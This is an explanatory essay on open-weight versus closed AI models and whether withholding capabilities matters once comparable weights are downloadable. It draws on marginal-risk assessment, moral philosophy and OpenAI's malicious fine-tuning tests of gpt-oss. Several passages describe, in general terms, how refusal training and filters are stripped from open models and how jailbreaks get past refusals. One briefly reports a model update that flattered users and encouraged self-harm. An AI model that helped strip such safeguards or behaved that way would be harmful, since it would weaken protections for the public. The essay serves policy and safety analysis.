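# The strongest open-weight AI model as the floor for deployment restraint

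## Open weights, closed models and what withholding a capability means

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is available only through services that its developer runs or licenses, so the developer can monitor how people use it and cut them off. The strongest models are closed. Their developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, sometimes withhold some of their models' capabilities, usually because they fear misuse in hacking or biology. Other developers, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of models that are some months behind.

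Anyone can obtain the strongest open-weight model, whatever closed developers promise one another, and this creates a difficulty for people who want AI companies to show restraint. The floor is the capability of that model at a given date. The lead is the set of capabilities that the best closed models have and the best open-weight models lack. Some people conclude that a closed developer gains little by withholding anything at or below the floor, and that agreements to withhold more are futile or even harmful. Whether they are right depends partly on what a download contains and what a company can still control after publishing a model's weights.

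### Weights and access

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with a user's input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful. Since training is the expensive part and the weights are its result, whoever holds the weights has the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such files. At two bytes per weight, that comes to about 5.6 terabytes. No single consumer graphics card can run the model, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 pointed out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, but organisations can run it on their own or rented servers, and smaller open-weight models fit on a personal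 device.

Someone who downloads a model sends requests to a program on the machine where the files are stored, and the developer sees none of them. The user can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on new examples to change how it behaves. Someone who uses a closed model sends each request over the internet to computers that the developer or a licensed partner controls, and gets back only the answer. The requests go through a website or an API, which lets other software submit them. The operator knows which account sent each request, and the developer can change the model overnight.

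Many people use open-weight models through hosted services too, but with these models anyone may set up such a service. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026, demand overwhelmed its computers and within three days the company stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organisations host and modify K3.

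"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Open source traditionally means that code, data and methods are all public, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Someone who downloads such a model can therefore run and alter it but cannot rebuild it from scratch. This hardly matters for the question of withholding, because the weights are enough to use whatever the model can do.

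The files also come with a licence that may forbid certain uses, but this is a weak barrier. Özcan and colleagues cite an allegation that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited it.

### Which safeguards survive publication

Closed developers use several safeguards at once, and most of them depend on control of access. Classifiers, which are separate programs that inspect requests and answers, block the dangerous ones. Staff and software monitor accounts for patterns of misuse. The company can check who its customers are, ban those who break its rules, patch a fault or take the whole model offline. All of this happens outside the model itself, on computers the developer controls. A developer can publish a classifier alongside its weights, but each user then decides whether to run it, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight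 AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who has the model can trivially switch such a filter off.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026 shows how much current practice depends on controlling access to models. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), both models reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own risk scale and the "high" level for biology and chemistry. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters, which would not have covered downloaded copies if it had published the weights.

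Other safeguards are part of the weights and are copied with them. The most common is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter model Mistral Large 4 at the start of November. It claims that the model declines an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three public tests, the highest rate of any open model. In the same announcement, Mistral warned that the protections it runs on its own API do not cover copies that customers host, and that those customers must build their own, according to the Russian site iXBT (*Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*, 2026). Fine-tuning also weakens refusal training, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

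A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues regard this as one of the more durable options, and the studies they review give it qualified support. Filtering has sharply reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. One team achieved this with less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it discarded many harmless documents. Another team found that filtering did little for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology because the knowledge that helps attackers also helps defenders, and nobody has yet shown that filtering can separate the two.

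Even a perfect filter would differ from access control, because every user of an open-weight model gets the same weights. The developer cannot give an ability to a hospital's security team while withholding it from a gang that extorts hospitals.

Closed models can still be misused, because users find jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) for both closed and open models. But the developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak for everyone the same day it hears of it, while the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a better version and hope that people switch.

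### Why a developer cannot take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. Open-weight models, in the words of Özcan and colleagues, "come with no undo button". Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o case with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If a similar fault were found in that model, OpenAI could delete its own page, which would make the model harder to find, but existing copies would still work and their owners could share them.

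Users may value the permanence of open weights, because nobody can switch off a model that they hold on their own machines. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model small enough to run on the handset. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and according to iXBT this raised demand for European models outside the reach of American export controls. Open weights also help researchers. A Chinese developer published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, which let independent groups study the safety of a model close to the frontier. A developer has to weigh these benefits against the hazards of permanence before it publishes, because it cannot withdraw the weights afterwards.

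### Forms of withholding

Withholding means delaying, limiting or refusing public access to a capability that a developer already has. It takes four main forms.

The mildest form of withholding is delay, in which the developer finishes a model but waits to release it, perhaps to test it longer or to give defenders time. Delay often becomes a staged release, in which access widens step by step. Ruberry (2026) reported one such case in September in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. Developers of open-weight models can delay too. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October and at first offered it only through its own services, promising on the Kimi blog to release the weights by 4 November. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 5 November, so K3.1 Pro was in practice a closed model for twelve days.

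A developer can also release a model to selected users, or give the public a version with some abilities blocked. Anthropic does both. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, and Mythos only to members of trusted-access programmes. The company kept this split for version 5.2 in November. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allow it to offer Fable to all users. Organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, at the same price.

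Blocking also hurts honest users, because filters catch harmless requests too. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1 did, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which implies that Fable 5.1 wrongly blocked a good many. Blocking also depends entirely on closed weights, because the model that Fable users already pay for has the ability, and Anthropic withholds only permission to use it.

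The strictest form of withholding is not to release the model at all. The developer keeps it for its own staff, or shelves it. Even then, the model may help the developer build its next one faster.

A company can decide alone when, to whom and with what safeguards it releases a model. In a deployment agreement, several developers make a shared commitment on these choices. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, final since July 2025, is a voluntary example. It advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt safety measures before release, and Mistral has reportedly committed to it. Parallel promises fall just short of an agreement. For example, OpenAI announced that it would admit some form of embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company, while Anthropic took safety steps unilaterally. The newsletter writer thezvi covered both in *AI #197*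 in December 2026.

### The leading models in late 2026

Which closed model is strongest depends on the measure. On 27 October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, with 58 points to 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then released new flagship models within a ten-day period in November. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that by the end of the month Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index at its most expensive setting and tied with its rivals at 62 one setting lower. On Arena, where people compare anonymous answers and vote, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in the last week of November and Fable 5.2 ranked eighth (IT之家, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026).

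Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best claim to being the strongest model with downloadable weights. In October, before Moonshot released the weights, Artificial Analysis gave it 46. The best models with weights already available, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4.1 Flash from DeepSeek, scored 32. Moonshot posted the files on 5 November, making 46 the floor. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the model 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models in early December. Mistral, citing its own figures, claims that Large 4 ranks first among open-weight models on two coding benchmarks.

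| Model | Developer | How the public reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, United States | Hosted services |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic, United States | Hosted services, verified organisations only |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI, United States | Hosted services |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google, United States | Hosted services |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba, China | Hosted services |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | Download |
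| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Download |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | Download |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Download |

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and commentators often treat "open-weight" and "Chinese" as the same category, though they are different. Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max, which it launched in November, only through its API, so a rule against open weights would not affect it. A rule against Chinese models would still leave people able to download Mistral Large 4, which is French, and gpt-oss, which OpenAI published even though it keeps its flagship models closed.

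The lead of closed models over open ones varies by task. K3.1 Pro beat every closed model that Artificial Analysis ran in October on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, but scored 34% to GPT-6 Astra's 63% on a scientific counterpart. On the hacking benchmark ExploitGym, Moonshot's own figures put it at 20.7, against 42.4 for GPT-6 Astra. Hacking is one of the abilities that closed developers most want to restrict, and their lead means they still have something to withhold, though Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay before open models catch up at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about four months in general. Each new open-weight release permanently reduces what closed developers can withhold.

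## The argument that withholding is pointless, step by step

Critics of withholding start from there. The dispute became public in July 2026, after Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models. Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, by chief executive Dario Amodei, mentioned reports that some American officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, opposed restrictions. Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Anthropic was the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

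Most of that debate was about whether governments should restrict open-weight models. People reason in much the same way about whether closed developers gain anything by restricting their own models, though that is a different question.

### The steps

For a single developer and a single capability, the argument runs as follows.

1. Anyone can download a model that has the capability.
2. People who would misuse the capability can do as much with the downloaded model as with a closed one.
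3. So withholding the capability prevents no harm.
4. Withholding costs the developer users and revenue.

The conclusion is that the developer has little reason to withhold a capability. Suppose an open-weight model can find a certain kind of flaw in web servers. If Anthropic blocks Claude Fable from finding such flaws, an extortion gang uses the open-weight model instead, and Anthropic loses the security consultants who wanted Fable for honest work.

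Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 only if the gang switches. A well-organised gang probably will, but someone who would have acted on a whim, with a chatbot already on their phone, may not bother to find and install a replacement. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects that restrictions will not keep advanced capabilities from "sophisticated actors", which leaves open how restrictions would affect everyone else.

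The conclusion also depends on the assumption that preventing misuse is the only reason to withhold. A developer may hold a model back because testing is unfinished or because the model behaves in ways the developer did not intend, and an open-weight rival removes neither reason. Step 4 also gives a developer little reason to end forms of withholding that lose few customers, such as a filter that blocks a handful of requests about pathogens.

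Step 1 has to be checked separately for each ability, because a closed model can match the floor in one, such as command-line work, and be far above it in another, such as hacking.

To extend the argument from one developer to agreements among several, its supporters need three more premises.

5. The lead is short, so whatever closed developers withhold becomes downloadable within months.
6. The floor rises at the same pace whatever closed developers do.
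7. Restraint sends users to less guarded models.

### Three claims that people run together

People use these premises to support three claims of very different strength.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Withholding gains nothing below the floor | The ability is downloadable (1), and the download serves misusers equally well (2) |
| Withholding gains little just above the floor | The lead is short (5), the download will serve misusers equally well when it comes (2), and nobody can make good use of the months in between |
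| Agreements to withhold are futile | Everything in the row above, for every ability the agreement covers; the floor rises regardless (6); and publishers of open weights never join |

The claim about abilities below the floor has the widest support, including from people who worry about open models. The United States government acted on something close to it in January 2025, when it placed export controls on the weights of certain closed models but exempted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the government cannot effectively restrict the spread of a capability once the weights are public. The Open Source Initiative applies the point to Chinese models in *Openness Made All of This Possible*: "Restrictions do not make those models disappear." Amodei uses the same reasoning against a ban on American firms using open-weight models. He thinks a ban would do nothing about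 cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he still supports safeguards. He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed, to catch dangerous abilities before they become part of the floor.

For an ability just above the floor, step 1 is false, because nobody can download it yet. The most forceful case for releasing it anyway is *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small number of organisations access to Claude Mythos, which had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, so that defenders would have a head start. Within weeks, R Street writes, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same codebases by running several older open-weight models in parallel.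 The Japanese developer Sakana AI reported that a similar system matched Mythos. R Street concludes that a company can restrict a model but not a capability.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it comes from the firms' own reports and because flaws in code are easier to find when someone has just shown that they are there. If the results hold up, they show that the ability was already below the floor in April and that Anthropic had misjudged where the floor was. They would not show that withholding an ability that really is above the floor achieves nothing.

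The value of withholding a model depends on what people can do with the delay. Özcan and colleagues put the time open models take to catch up at "only a few months". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lead at about six months and expects it to last. The post is neutral on open weights but counts those months as valuable, because if closed models are safe and open ones are not, people can use the closed ones to warn others and plan before the danger spreads. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* gives a reason for caution with frontier models, which may pose unfamiliar risks, while the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood. The value of a delay also depends on the threat. Six months is long enough to fix many software flaws. Against a weaponised virus, Amodei expects defence to take years even in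 the best case, so the same delay would postpone the danger without giving defenders time to prepare fully.

The claim that agreements are futile needs the strongest evidence. R Street argues that users go elsewhere whenever the United States makes its models harder to use. It does not discuss agreements between developers, but the same reasoning applies to them. R Street's main example is the export-control order of 12 June 2026, which took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide for 18 days. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM 5.2 as a free download, and hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how to strip its safety controls. Astral Codex Ten reports that supporters of open weights express the general worry as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". But R Street gives no figure for how many users moved, and a government order that cuts off every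 customer is much harsher than an agreement among companies to block certain requests. Even if users do move, an agreement is futile only if displacement cancels its whole benefit. If displacement outweighs the benefit, the agreement is self-defeating, meaning that it increases the harm it was meant to reduce.

If distillation explains why the lead is short, that premise is also in tension with the premise that the floor rises regardless of what closed developers do. Amodei says distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that, if the claims about distillation are right, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". In that case, the lead is short partly because closed developers release their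 best models, and withholding them would slow the floor's rise.

The July letter makes none of the three claims. Its signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. They also concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them. OpenAI signed the letter and still restricts the hacking abilities of its own strongest models. This is consistent, since a company can support publishing weights in general and still hold back abilities that no published model has.

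### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers have long argued about excuses of this kind. Kagan (2011) explains that they are troubling because the results are bad if enough people do something, yet what any one of them does seems to make no difference. The best-known discussion is a 1975 essay by Jonathan Glover, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research but points out, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses.

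But this argument seems to excuse almost anything. Glover observes that you can always find someone to work as a hired killer or to supervise a gas chamber. Most people don't take the excuse seriously in those cases, but Glover thinks anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to rebut.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help much. Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover argues that a full description of the scientist's act includes the fact that an equally qualified person would replace him. If everyone in exactly that position took the job, the result would be the same as if he alone did. Glover's own reply is that acts that seem to make no difference usually have side effects. A scientist who declines can do something useful instead, and a refusal on principle may lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues. Glover uses the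 term "spirals" for side effects that feed on themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. He admits that side effects will not always be enough. Pomona College's lecture notes *Making No Difference* (2021) summarise his position: "If your action would genuinely make no difference, it isn't wrong."

If a leading company sells unrestricted hacking tools because an open model offers something similar, one side effect is that its closed rivals will find it harder to defend their restrictions to customers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) similarly argues that companies that build ethically dubious models put those that refuse at a competitive disadvantage. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, it also appeals to integrity, the idea that it matters whether we are the ones who build the bad model. Glover distrusts that appeal because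 other people may suffer when someone protects their own integrity by refusing to act, as a hospital would if it could not get a capable model to test its own defences.

The comparison with the hired killer is unfair to a developer below the floor. Killing for hire has no legitimate beneficiaries, whereas most people use a general-purpose model for honest work. The weapons scientist's case differs too, because he relies on a prediction about who will replace him, while an open-weight model already on Hugging Face cannot be recalled. Above the floor, the developer is in the scientist's position, predicting that someone will publish the same ability in a few months. Even if the prediction is right, timing matters. Derek Parfit, in the draft *What We Together Do* (1988), holds that killing is wrong only if it shortens the victim's life. By the same reasoning, a wave of attacks that starts six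 months early does harm even if it would have come anyway.

Parfit's earlier book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a stricter test. Parfit first defines an act as harming people only if they would have been harmed less without it. He then imagines two men who shoot someone at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed. By this definition neither man harms the victim, yet it is absurd to say that neither acts wrongly. So Parfit adds that an act that harms no one can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. This seems to count against a closed developer that releases capabilities people can already download, since the developer and the open-weight publisher both supply the attacker.

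Another of Parfit's cases points the other way. X tricks someone into drinking a deadly poison. Y can save a third person's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned victim immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks that Y should do it and that X alone is responsible for the death, because Y would not have acted if X had not poisoned the victim. A closed developer is like Y if it would have kept an ability restricted had nobody else published it, and if releasing it now does real good. A developer that would have released the ability anyway is more like one of the two gunmen. Some companies write this kind of condition into their policies as a competitor clause, which lets them relax a safeguard if a rival releases a comparable model without it.

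By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind and decided that we never need to appeal to what people do together. We can judge each choice by its expected effects, given what the person has reason to believe. If each gunman expected to be the only one shooting, each acted wrongly. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects the 1984 view, but it holds that the difference between permissible and wrongful acts lies in the agent's intentions.

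The 1988 draft is useful to developers for its discussion of people who can reach a good outcome only together. If holding back involves no sacrifice, Parfit thinks each of them should do it on the slightest chance that enough others will too. If it does involve a sacrifice, a person who holds back alone makes matters slightly worse. Two closed developers whose models have the same ability above the floor are in this position. The outcome is best if both withhold it. If only one does, attackers get the ability from the other, and the careful developer has lost business for nothing. *Reasons and Persons* describes a solution, a conditional agreement in which each party promises to act if everyone else makes the same promise. So above the floor, a developer who thinks "my restraint alone makes no difference" has a reason to seek an agreement. Below the floor, an agreement among closed developers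 does not help, because the people who published the weights are not party to it.

Developers rarely know for certain that a downloaded model is as useful to an attacker as their own. Parfit warns against treating very small chances as zero when the stakes are high. His example is a voter with a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election, whose vote can still be worth casting because the result affects two hundred million people. Similarly, withholding a model is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that a release leads to an attack that open models would not have made possible, *H* is the damage from that attack, and *C* is the cost of withholding, including the cost to honest users. For instance, a hypothetical 1% chance of an attack causing $5 billion in damage would justify spending up to $50 million to avoid it.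 Step 3 of the argument in effect treats *p* as zero. Marginal-risk assessment is meant to check that by comparing a release with what existing models and tools already allow.

### The floor, a race to the bottom and a minimum price

The floor set by open-weight models is a level of capability that can only rise, and a new open-weight release can raise it even if every closed developer keeps its standards. This differs from a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their standards in response to one another until all of them are worse off than if they had held firm. An open-weight release can start such a race if closed developers respond by cutting tests or safeguards. The argument that withholding is pointless assumes that one company's release changes nothing, including what its rivals do. A developer that uses this argument to defend an unrestricted release therefore has to show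 that its rivals will not follow.

The floor also differs from a legal minimum price in that nobody sets it by decree, developers are free to release weaker models, and no government can abolish it once the weights are in circulation.

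## Marginal risk: measuring a release against what is already available

A developer that calls withholding a model pointless is claiming that its release would add little to what attackers can already do. This addition is usually called marginal risk. If R₀ is the expected harm without the release and R₁ is the expected harm with it, marginal risk is R₁ − R₀. Most disagreements are about R₀, the baseline, because it depends on what attackers would use instead.

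*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, applied the idea to benefits as well as risks in its 2024 report on open weights. It counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from comparable closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights already in circulation. The last condition amounts to a comparison with the floor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar definition and warns that marginal risk is hard to estimate because a model's effect after release depends so much on context.

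### The steps of an assessment

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling in computer security. Suppose a closed developer is deciding whether to stop blocking requests for scam emails tailored to one victim. The developer first describes the threat, including who would send the emails and with what resources, since a lone hacker and a state agency work differently. It then estimates the existing risk, which is not zero because criminals wrote such emails long before chatbots. Next it looks at existing defences, such as spam filters and fraud laws.

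The developer then asks how much risk the release would add. The added risk may be very small if the model repeats what is on Wikipedia, but large if it makes a new kind of harm practical or overwhelms a defence, as AI-generated images of child abuse could overwhelm the police. The developer also considers how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the help of the same models. Finally, it states its assumptions, such as how fast the cost of running models will fall.

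Many assessments are vague about the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify the attacker's skills, money and time before running any tests, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance. However, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and republish it for ordinary users to download. An assessment that assumes an unskilled attacker must remove the safeguards alone will therefore set the baseline too low.

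Few studies complete all the steps. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded only that the six were insufficient evidence that open models add risk, not that the studies were wrong. Because of the same gaps, the studies also cannot show that open models add no risk. One structural reason for the shortage of evidence, according to NTIA, is that researchers mostly study models that are already public. Evidence that would justify holding a model back may therefore arrive only after its release.

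### How the baseline changes the answer

In this hypothetical example, a novice trying to break into a company's network succeeds 7% of the time with a new closed model if the developer releases it unrestricted. All figures in this table are invented.

| What the novice would use otherwise | Chance of success | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2% | 5 percentage points |
| Rival closed models, with safeguards | 5% | 2 points |
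| The best open-weight model | 6% | 1 point |

The developer's critics can correctly say that the release more than triples the risk, while the developer can correctly say that it raises the risk by a sixth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

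Studies of whether models help people with biological or cyber attacks traditionally use web search as the comparison, which measures everything AI has added. For a decision about one release, the better baseline is whatever attackers would use if the developer withheld the model. Attackers who know their options will choose the best one, here the open-weight model, but others won't bother to install anything. Suppose attackers succeed 2% of the time with web search, 6% with the open-weight model and 7% with the new model. If 80% of would-be attackers would otherwise use the open-weight model and 20% would use web search, the baseline is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 2% = 5.2%. The release then adds 1.8 percentage points, rather than the 1 point it would add if everyone used the open-weight model.

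Closed rivals are harder to use as a baseline because the marginal risk estimate then depends on how well their safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed releases are intrinsically safer. Developers also choose different baselines. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some compare a new model with human performance, and others with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. Two companies can therefore both report a small marginal risk but mean different things by it.

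### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Because OpenAI could not take the weights back after release, its researchers tested both the model it planned to publish and what an attacker could turn that model into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call their method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

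They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it further. They then took that attacker's role with the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, first using reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They also trained one version in biology, with a web browser and specialist questions, and another in hacking, with 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

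The team tested whether either version reached the "High" level on OpenAI's risk scale, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. This test is absolute because the result does not depend on other models. The team also ran a marginal test in biology, comparing its fine-tuned model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests.

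| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models | Against o3 | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical "tacit" knowledge, multiple choice | Level with Kimi K2 | One point ahead | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 | Behind | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Long written questions about biological threats | Within noise of all three | Behind | Above the experts' score of about 20% |
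| Errors in unpublished protocols | Ahead of all three, by a statistically significant margin | Behind | Below 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile |

On four further tests that OpenAI worked on with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. The version fine-tuned for hacking improved little. It scored three points below o3 on professional-level challenges, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them, and that many attempts would probably deter an intruder who wanted to stay unnoticed on a live system.

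OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that neither version reached High. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The floor rose while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss generally did better. Then other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI found were competitive with its fine-tuned model in biology. These releases reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss within weeks, although gpt-oss itself was no safer.

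### Weaknesses in the gpt-oss tests

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss because they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival model. This understates what attackers could already get from other open-weight models and so overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss, which somewhat strengthens the reassuring conclusion. The comparison with o3 errs in the other direction. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public never had, as an upper limit on what an attacker might extract through jailbreaks. Attackers could probably get less than that from the public version. For hacking, they compared gpt-oss only with o3 and did not measure what it added to existing open-weight models.

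The tests may also have missed some of what a determined attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training sets were small, their software tools were simple, and their hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Some results had margins of error several points wide. The one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge is also doubtful, because o3 ranks first on that test in the model card, which covers the slightly later version that OpenAI released.

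OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation non-profit METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the twelve that the reviewers marked as urgent. One of the three urgent recommendations it declined was to estimate how far open models could help with requests that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, so the exercise would reveal little. That is fair, but it also means the questions were too innocuous to measure one of the main reasons an attacker might choose an open model, which is that it will answer what closed models won't.

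Test scores also don't measure how easily people can run a model. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, so many more people can run it than a model with the same scores that needs a rack of machines.

The result applies to August 2025, when, according to Wallace and colleagues, the best models were well below High for hacking. By November 2026, OpenAI rated its closed GPT-6.2 Astra at the next level up, Critical, and the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. The finding that gpt-oss added little therefore doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro also added little.

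The method has lasted better than the numbers. Tse and colleagues, from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, published their framework in November 2026. They treat tests under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before any open-weight release, and they recommend stricter capability limits for open models than for closed ones. They describe Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of caution. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access through hosted services followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai co-wrote that account. They also acknowledge that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline.

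### Small increments accumulate

Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open-weight releases could push capabilities to High or critical levels without any single release making a clear jump. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose that developers release models in turn and each model adds 5% to the risk left by the one before. After *n* releases, total risk is 1.05ⁿ times its starting level, so ten releases raise it by about 63% and fifteen releases more than double it. Yet each developer can truthfully say that its own release added only 5%.

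Measurement error makes the problem worse. If a test cannot reliably detect differences smaller than five points, ten successive developers can each report that their model is "within noise" of the best existing one while the best model improves substantially.

The sum holds only if every release adds risk and defences do not improve. Tse and colleagues make the level of acceptable risk depend partly on society's resilience, so the same model may be tolerable once people have fixed the software it can attack. A closed model that only matches the floor for the attackers in question adds no risk, however many companies release one. Risk accumulates when releases go slightly beyond what people already have and developers treat the small increases as zero.

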